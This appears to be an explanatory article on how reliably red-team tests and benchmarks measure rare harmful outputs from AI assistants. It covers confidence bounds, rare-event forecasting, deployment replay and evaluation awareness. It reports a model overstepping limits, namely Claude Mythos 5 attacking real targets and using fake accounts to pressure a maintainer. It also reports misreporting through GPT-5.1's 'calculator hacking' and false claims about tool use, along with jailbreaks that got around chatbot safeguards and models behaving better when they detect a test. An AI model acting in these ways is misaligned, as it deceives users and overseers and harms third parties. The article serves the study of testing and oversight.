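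A model can get a clean result even if it fails much more often than its developer would accept. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of a clean result on AdvBench. If ten companies each tested such a model, about six could truthfully report finding no harmful responses. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance of a clean result.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
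|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Near zero | Near zero |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Near zero |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

### What the bound allows at a million requests

Multiplying the bound by the number of requests gives the number of failures a developer should be prepared for after a clean result. After 520 clean prompts, that is up to about 5,700 harmful responses per million requests. After 2,100 it is about 1,400, and after 10,000 it is about 300. Reducing it to one would take about three million clean prompts. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does the same arithmetic for a target of one failure in a billion, which would take roughly three billion runs without a failure.

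A million requests is not many for a popular assistant. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

This conversion works only if the million requests come from the same source as the test prompts. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, so its bound applies to a million requests of that kind, which ordinary users rarely send.

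### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound doesn't show how much more confident a developer should be after a test than before it. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same result would be under two hypotheses. One hypothesis is that the model has an unacceptable harm rate *p*<sub>u</sub>, and the other is that it has a lower, acceptable rate *p*<sub>s</sub>. For a clean result on *n* prompts, the ratio is

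Λ<sub>0</sub> = [(1 − *p*<sub>u</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

In most of Kaur's examples, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, the safer model would pass all 520 prompts 7.4% of the time and the riskier one 0.54% of the time, so a clean result is 13.7 times as likely from the safer model. Someone who thought the two models equally likely before the test should be 93% sure afterward that they have the safer one.

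If the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the two models would pass 59% and 77% of the time. A clean result is then only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, and someone who was 50% confident that they had tested the safer model should become 56% confident. At 0.01% and 0.005%, the factor is 1.03, so a clean result is almost no help in telling the models apart.

Kaur solved the formula for the number of prompts a test needs. The table gives the riskier model's harm rate, and the safer model's rate is half that.

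| What a clean result should achieve | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds twofold toward the safer model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the riskier model's chance of passing below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The shift in the odds that a developer needs depends on how much damage each possible mistake would do. If releasing the riskier model would do 100 times as much damage as needlessly delaying the safer one, and the two seemed equally likely at the start, the developer needs a hundredfold shift. If other evidence had already made the safer model ten times as likely, a tenfold shift would be enough.

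AdvBench is large enough for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold when the harm rate in question is 1%, and Kaur uses this to argue against critics who consider such tests nearly worthless. But for harms a hundred times rarer, the test would need to be nearly a hundred times as large. Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. At that size, a clean result can't shift the odds even twofold if the riskier model's rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging such tests and look for other kinds of evidence.

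The limit of 100,000 is debatable, since Perez and colleagues sent a chatbot 500,000 machine-written questions in 2022. However, the questions would have to be close to independent, and even a very accurate judge would raise some false alarms in a test of that size. A developer with a larger budget could raise the limit, but each tenfold reduction in the harm rate would still require ten times as many prompts.

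Clean results are weak evidence about rare harms whether a harm rate is compared with half that rate or with zero. A model that never fails is only 1.7 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts as a model with a 0.1% harm rate.

Developers often want to show that a new model fails less often than the old one, which is harder. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance would be only 22.6%.

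### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur shows that whether one failure should count for more than any number of passes depends on how common the harm is. The table uses Kaur's formulas to show which model each result favors, and by what factor, in a test of 520 prompts.

| Harm rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Safer model, 13.7 | Safer model, 6.8 |
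| 0.5% and 0.25% | Safer model, 3.7 | Safer model, 1.8 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | Safer model, 1.7 | Riskier model, 1.2 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Safer model, 1.3 | Riskier model, 1.5 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | Safer model, 1.03 | Riskier model, 1.9 |

In the first row, the riskier model would fail about five times on average and the safer one two to three times. A clean result would be surprising from either, but much more so from the riskier model. In the last row, both models would almost certainly pass, so a pass does very little to distinguish them. A failure would be about twice as likely to come from the riskier model.

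For a test of 520 prompts, the two results carry equal weight when the riskier model's rate is about 0.13%. The rate at which they carry equal weight is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

Kaur says a clean result outweighs a single failure everywhere above the crossover. That is correct about the strength of the evidence, but it can mislead, because above about 0.27% a single failure also favors the safer model. The riskier model would on average have failed more than once. The two results support opposite conclusions, with the clean one stronger, only between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

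The comparison also assumes that both candidate models fail sometimes, so it doesn't apply to a claim that an assistant never fails. Kaur treats that claim as a separate question about whether a model can produce the harmful output at all. A reproducible failure is strong evidence that it can, but a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't.

### Attacks that work on every model, or on none

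The same reasoning applies to skilled attackers, who don't draw prompts at random. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the chance that a whole attack procedure succeeds against an unsafe model (*q*<sub>1</sub>) and against a safe one (*q*<sub>0</sub>). If the procedure fails, that result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>).

Suppose a team's attack succeeds against unsafe models 90% of the time and against safe ones 10% of the time. If the attack fails against a new model, that result is 9 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe (0.9/0.1). If a second, independent team with the same success rates also fails, the factor rises to 81. If unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of a fixed set of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to match the evidence from the first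 team's failure.

If the attack instead succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, it fails 10% of the time against each, so the factor is 1 and a failure provides no evidence. An attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones is only slightly better. Five failed campaigns with it would give a combined factor of 7.6, less than the factor from one failed campaign with the first attack. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, but they show why a high success rate against weak models doesn't make an attack a good test. AISI's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested, so their success does little to distinguish one system from another, and the time they take is more informative.

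An attack that works on no model is just as uninformative, as with the fixed attack that Nasr and colleagues tried against GPT-5 Mini. Testers can discover this problem only by first trying the attack on a model they know is unsafe, such as a version of the target that no longer tends to refuse. Kaur calls this a positive control, a term from laboratory science. If the attack also fails on the unsafe model, the testers know their attack is weak.

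A few control runs can't establish that an attack is strong. If it succeeds in all five runs, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 55%. If we use 55% instead of 90%, and still assume a 10% success rate against safe models, a failure against the target is twice as likely if the target is safe as if it is unsafe.

Estimating the success rate against safe models is harder, because testers need a model they already have good reason to consider safe. If no such model is available, Kaur suggests using the highest plausible rate, since this can only understate the evidence.

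A positive control can also mislead testers if the target detects the test and behaves better than usual. Suppose the attack succeeds 90% of the time against the control but would succeed only 30% of the time against an unsafe target that detects the test. The testers would calculate a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9, when the correct one is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3.

### Why a hundred linked attempts are one trial

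Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert to a model as one trial if the expert chose each message based on the previous reply. The messages depend on one another and may all rest on the same mistaken idea about the model's weaknesses. A new trial would need a different person or a fresh run of the software, with nothing carried over.

A hundred independent trials without a success would put the 95% upper bound on the attack's chance of success at about 3%, while one trial without a success puts it at 95%. Five failed campaigns, each counted as one trial, lower the bound to 45%, and getting it down to 5% would take 59. Kaur thinks developers are most likely to misuse the formulas in their own favor by counting messages as trials. The same caution applies to bounties that report failures per million attempts, because a few hundred people made all the attempts and each person's attempts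 were related.

Fixed prompt sets have a milder version of this problem. They often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one of these will probably refuse the others. The formula that survey statisticians use for repeated answers from one person, which showed how little Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers added, also applies here. If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts hold about as much information as 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, that raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur recommends a statistical model designed for clustered data for an exact answer.

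Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how clustering can make even a carefully reported result ambiguous. The company tested the model on 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four cases in which a response was more harmful than a standard refusal. Four prompts out of 328 is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Kaur calls this informative, but it is a rate per prompt, whereas users receive individual responses, of which Anthropic judged 1,640.

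The number of harmful responses among the 1,640 is unknown. If one bad response in five was enough for a prompt to count as a failure, the number could be anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would give the lowest rate in that range. It would also wrongly treat five answers to one prompt as separate pieces of evidence, since Anthropic noted that in one of the four cases the model was disrupted in about half of its sampled responses. Reporting how many responses failed for each prompt would have resolved the ambiguity.

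### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

When a test samples only one response per prompt, a prompt that draws a harmful response half the time can pass, as can one that does so once in a million times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences in probability to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability (its chance of drawing a harmful response) and look at how quickly the highest values rise as they add prompts.

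The researchers ran their main experiments mostly on Anthropic models, covering 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological subjects. For each, an attacker model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts. Sampling enough responses to measure tiny probabilities would have taken too much computation, so the researchers usually calculated the probability that the model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses every other way of wording the same answer.

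The forecast has four steps:

1. Convert each prompt's elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). The score rises with *p* and spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, estimate *S*, the share of prompts that would score higher.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative.
4. Extend the line. The score that one prompt in *n* exceeds is ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back into a probability through *p* = e<sup>−e<sup>−ψ</sup></sup>.

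A straight line on this scale means that −ln *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10<sup>−4</sup> and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10<sup>−3</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 10<sup>−2.25</sup>, or 0.6%, the worst of 100,000 about 2%, and the worst of a million about 5%. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, gives reasons to expect a straight line under fairly general conditions, but it doesn't guarantee one.

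Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts by using a small set of prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability in a larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

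The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these large errors concerned probabilities so small that the error made little practical difference, but a developer who relied on a single forecast could still be badly wrong.

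In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked each one for a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of eliciting that information would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that a model gives at least one harmful response when it answers *n* prompts once each. If *p* is the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful response, this is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all *n* prompts, and it can be high even if every *p* is small. A million prompts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

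The forecasts depend on the test prompts and the deployment prompts coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by drawing both from one pool. They suggest that a developer could approximate it by testing on past conversations or running a small trial release. They acknowledge that real attackers change their prompts in response to the model and that people find new uses for it, neither of which they tested.

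The method can fail on messages from real users. In a later study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 prompts.

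According to Schwarzer and Niekum, a good forecast requires that the line stay straight well beyond the test data and that the test include the kinds of prompt that turn out to be most dangerous. Their example is a kind of prompt that makes up one in 100 million prompts and usually gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The ten highest test scores would then come from other kinds of prompt, and no method of extending the line could correct for that.

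They propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error while discouraging it from becoming riskier. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly for safety did. The approach is promising, but the training prompts would still need to include the rare kind.

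### Estimating a rare failure with fewer samples

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated sampling because it takes so much compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes it as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Several methods from 2026 reduce the number of samples needed.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test misses when it checks only one response per request. They sent five small open models 313 harmful requests with no attack. When each model gave only its most likely response, four of the five complied with at most 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, the judge found at least one harmful response to many more of the requests.

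| Model | Most likely response only | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from judge errors, which accumulate over so many responses.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples, the researchers used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with compliance. They sampled responses from this version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The average of these weights, counting harmless responses as zero, estimates the original model's elicitation probability.

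Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times. A set of 500 ordinary samples has a 95% chance of containing none. If the unsafe version gives harmful responses 20% of the time, 500 of its samples will contain about 100 of them. In the simplest case, each harmful response has a weight of 0.0005, because the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce it. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate.

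In tests, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. It works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has an unusual failure that the unsafe version hardly ever produces, the samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low with no sign that it is wrong.

Angell and colleagues then used the method to examine small changes in wording. They had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For some requests, the paraphrases changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B's probability rose from about one in eight million for the original wording to 28% for the most harmful paraphrase. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be a very poor guide to other wordings of the same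 request.

The researchers could also predict the highest risk among unseen prompts from the estimates for 30% of the paraphrases. This was an easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most leading assistants. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

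Liu and colleagues' method uses the original model, so it doesn't need an unsafe version. The model writes many responses at once, and the software pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in harm. It copies promising ones in groups with few members and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. This puts more of the sampling into responses that might turn out harmful. The estimate is correct on average however the software forms the groups, although poor grouping makes individual estimates less reliable. If researchers later change their definition of harm, they can reuse the same responses.

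Both methods give estimates, which may be too high or too low. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead calculate a minimum for a prompt's elicitation probability, which is certain to be correct if the classifier that identifies harm is accurate. Their software steers the model toward harmful responses, records each distinct one it finds, and adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to them. The true elicitation probability cannot be lower than this total, because any harmful responses the search missed would only add to it. A developer can use the method to prove that a prompt is more dangerous than a clean sample suggests, but not that it is safe, because a low total may only mean that the search found few of the harmful responses.

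## Whether test results carry over to deployed assistants

A test that finds no harmful responses puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for the kinds of prompts and the version of the assistant that were tested. Users may send other prompts, and the product they use may have different filters, tools and instructions. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers have begun to measure these differences, and some now test new models on real conversations before release.

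### Test prompts and real requests

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured the similarity of prompts by shared words and by embeddings. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, depending on the method, but only about 0.06 to users' queries. By two other measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the users' queries, so testing on both doesn't bring a developer much closer to real use.

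Part of this gap is to be expected, because prompts on one theme always resemble one another more than they resemble prompts on every theme. Kaur also acknowledges that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use. The benchmarks clearly don't represent ordinary traffic, but they may resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

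A test can miss harm that is common in use if its prompts differ from real traffic. As an extreme example, suppose a model responds harmfully to every question of one kind and to no others. If that kind makes up one in a million test prompts but half of real traffic, the test will almost certainly find no harm, while the harm rate in use will be 50%. Real mismatches are much smaller, but a test that finds no harm puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use unless the developer has some evidence of how the test prompts relate to real ones.

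Rewording a harmful request can make a model much more likely to comply. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports an experiment with 647 harmful requests, each written in a blunt, an intermediate and an indirect version. The researchers sampled eight responses to each version from Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google. The model complied at least once with 1.9% of the blunt requests, 11.0% of the intermediate ones and 52.6% of the indirect ones.

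An indirect request might be milder, and the model would then be right to answer it. To check, the researchers graded the answers against the original request. For 344 requests, the model refused the blunt version every time but answered a softer one. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of these requests (86%). A test of only blunt requests would have missed nearly all of these harmful answers.

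### What OpenAI found in its own logs

OpenAI has compared test results with real conversations on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive GPT-5 models. A GPT-5 model checked the last response in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehavior.

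They compared the results with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI reports when it releases a model. The prompts come from real users, but OpenAI picked ones that had made earlier models misbehave. The table shows some of the changes from one model to the next.

| Change of model and category | Unsafe responses in the test | Unsafe responses in use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, extremism | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.1 to 2.0 |
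| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, help with violent crime | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, help with nonviolent crime | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |

The rate of help with nonviolent crime fell to zero in the test but hardly changed in use, and for sexual content the two rates moved in opposite directions. These examples include some of the worst mismatches. In 13 cases, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The test rate moved in the same direction in seven of them, moved in the opposite direction in three, and did not change in the other three, all of which concerned extremism. The test therefore has some value as a warning, but it is a poor guide to the size of a change.

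The test does not measure how common a harm is in deployed assistants. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 21.0% of the test's harassment prompts, more than 300 times the rate in use. The test was designed to be difficult, so this gap is not a defect, but a reader could easily mistake the 21% for a harm rate. The rates in use for all 11 categories of harmful content add up to about 0.3% of responses, and the true total is lower if some responses fell into more than one category.

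If the grader wrongly flagged one in 50,000 harmless responses, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 2 per 100,000, equal to the rate for extremism in GPT-5.1. The sample also covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, some of which people with something to hide may prefer.

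### Two failures that appeared after release

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test had found no extremist content from either GPT-5.1 or the model before it, yet the rate of such content in deployment rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, because at the earlier rate a million responses would contain only about one case. But the rate then fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, while the test result stayed at zero. The test left out the prompts that led these models to produce extremist content in deployment, and because every model scored zero, it couldn't show whether the rate had risen or fallen.

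The other failure was a new kind of misbehavior, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, probably because training had rewarded it for appearing to search. This is far less serious than help with violence, but it misleads users about where an answer came from. OpenAI didn't catch it in testing because nobody had thought to test for it. Adding prompts to the existing tests wouldn't have helped unless somebody had also recognized the behavior as a problem.

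Long conversations are another weak point. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade to the model. Experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. OpenAI's own testers had already found by 2024 that extended questioning could draw out increasingly dangerous biological guidance. A test that scores one response to one message can't detect this weakness, so a model could pass it even when its developer already knows about the problem.

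A product can also change while the model stays the same, so a figure from launch day can soon be out of date. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehavior and found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI had adjusted its instructions to the models during those periods, and users' requests may have changed too, so the researchers can't separate the causes.

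### The GAO's tests of four public chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs and policy questions for Congress, covertly tested finished products in the spring of 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on November 18, reports one result for each of the four chatbots GAO had identified as the most used in April: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

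Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four chatbots produced an attack plan that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. Safeguards responded in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got around them with common techniques. Its investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which is a stricter standard than compliance alone. The companies generally told GAO that they would keep improving safety.

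Four successes are enough to refute a claim that these products' safeguards reliably stop outsiders from planning such attacks. They also show that account suspensions, which laboratory tests often leave out, did not stop this group of testers. But four tests can't establish a success rate. They weren't random draws from all such attempts, and even if they had been, four successes out of four would only put the 95% lower bound on the rate at about 47%.

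The tests also can't be used to rank the chatbots, because each faced only one scenario and GAO labels the results A to D without saying which chatbot produced which plan. GAO adds that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots assembled it within hours when it would otherwise have taken weeks or months. Measuring the time saved properly would require a second group of planners working without a chatbot. The time needed with a chatbot could also vary with the topic and the user's experience, so a novice might have needed much longer than GAO's investigators.

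### How often models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Researchers have measured evaluation awareness by asking the model, reading its written reasoning and examining its internal activity.

Williams and colleagues used the first two methods on GPT-5.2. They showed the model records of its own work in a fresh session and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the work.

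| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning says that its alignment is being tested | 1.2–26.8% (tests of alignment only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers oversight or grading | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The tests were easy to spot, mainly because of features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests seem to have come from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The first two rows also show that a model can identify nearly every test when asked, even if it seldom mentions on its own that it might be in one.

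*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In every model studied, the best probe, given one test and one piece of other material, would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signal was already present in base models, grew during instruction tuning and then stayed about the same. However, such a probe may be detecting the style of exam questions rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested.

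### Mentioning a test and acting on it

When a model writes "this is probably a test" and then refuses a request, it might have refused anyway. To find out whether believing it is being tested changes the model's behavior, researchers have to change that belief while keeping the prompt the same.

In Anthropic's audits of its behavior, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Researchers found patterns of internal activity in the model that had become stronger during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Anthropic published the results in the model's 2025 system card, its report on testing the model, and *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, also describes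 the experiment.

This suggests that some of the model's good behavior in tests depended on recognizing that it was being tested. Another possible explanation is that suppressing a model's sense that something is suspicious also makes it less wary of requests that really are suspicious.

A later study by AISI and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reached a similar conclusion. As Bharadwaj summarizes it, newer open-weight models mention tests more often, and this makes them look safer than they are. The causal evidence comes from one model, Kimi K2.5, on one set of harmful requests.

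A broader experiment found a much smaller effect. Researchers gave eight open-weight models 500 items from each of four tests, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion. They inserted a sentence about being tested partway through a model's reasoning, or removed one already there, and had the model continue. The answers barely changed. Inserting the sentence at the start had a larger effect on political questions, shifting about 11% of answers toward neutrality. The models may therefore settle on an answer early and mention the test afterward. But the researchers used plain requests, which these models mostly refused already, so awareness of the test could not make them look much safer.

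The conflicting results may partly come from treating all mentions of tests alike. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates two kinds in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Sometimes the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its limits. It complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a test of instruction-following. Two models that mention tests equally often could have very different harm rates, and a developer who reduces total mentions may not have changed the ones that matter.

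Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real is at stake. A test could then overstate the harm rate in deployment.

A model can also act on the belief that it is being tested without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until the main model no longer mentioned tests. It still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like tasks, and the gap in a smaller model was about 65 points. Because the researchers trained this behavior into the models, the experiment shows only that the behavior can persist when a model doesn't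 mention tests. Something similar may happen without such training, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos has shown signs of recognizing tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

AISI tested whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research when working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. It calls the result encouraging but warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which these tests might not catch. Without being asked, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when asked. This complicates any comparison based on what models say.

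### Claude Mythos 5 and its "simulated" targets

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a model's statements about being tested. AISI ran a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The agents had access to the real internet, and AISI had some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

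The model often wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, so a developer might dismiss its behaviour as an artifact of testing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined that explanation by recreating the exercise in a simulated setting. The model again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

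The belief that the targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks, and may have been a justification the model produced along the way. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes a claim that the situation isn't real.

Good behavior is open to the same doubt. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The number of attacks alone can't settle this, because either cause would lower it.

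### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer can avoid many of these problems by testing a new model on conversations that people have already had with the old one. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, with personal details removed, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
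3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehavior and add any to the list of things to measure.
4. Have an automated grader measure how common each kind is, and treat that rate as a forecast.
5. After release, measure the same things in real use and compare.

The prompts in replayed conversations come from real use, so they are typical of it, and they don't look like test questions. On all three of the researchers' measures, GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness in replayed conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

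The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses. OpenAI improved its replay software and revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before the researchers looked at the data from actual use.

| Misbehavior | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about using tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
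| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts were almost exactly right about the threefold rise in false claims about tools but were 21 times too low for calculator hacking. Across all releases, when a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that the replays and Challenging Prompts both covered, the replays were right in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7.

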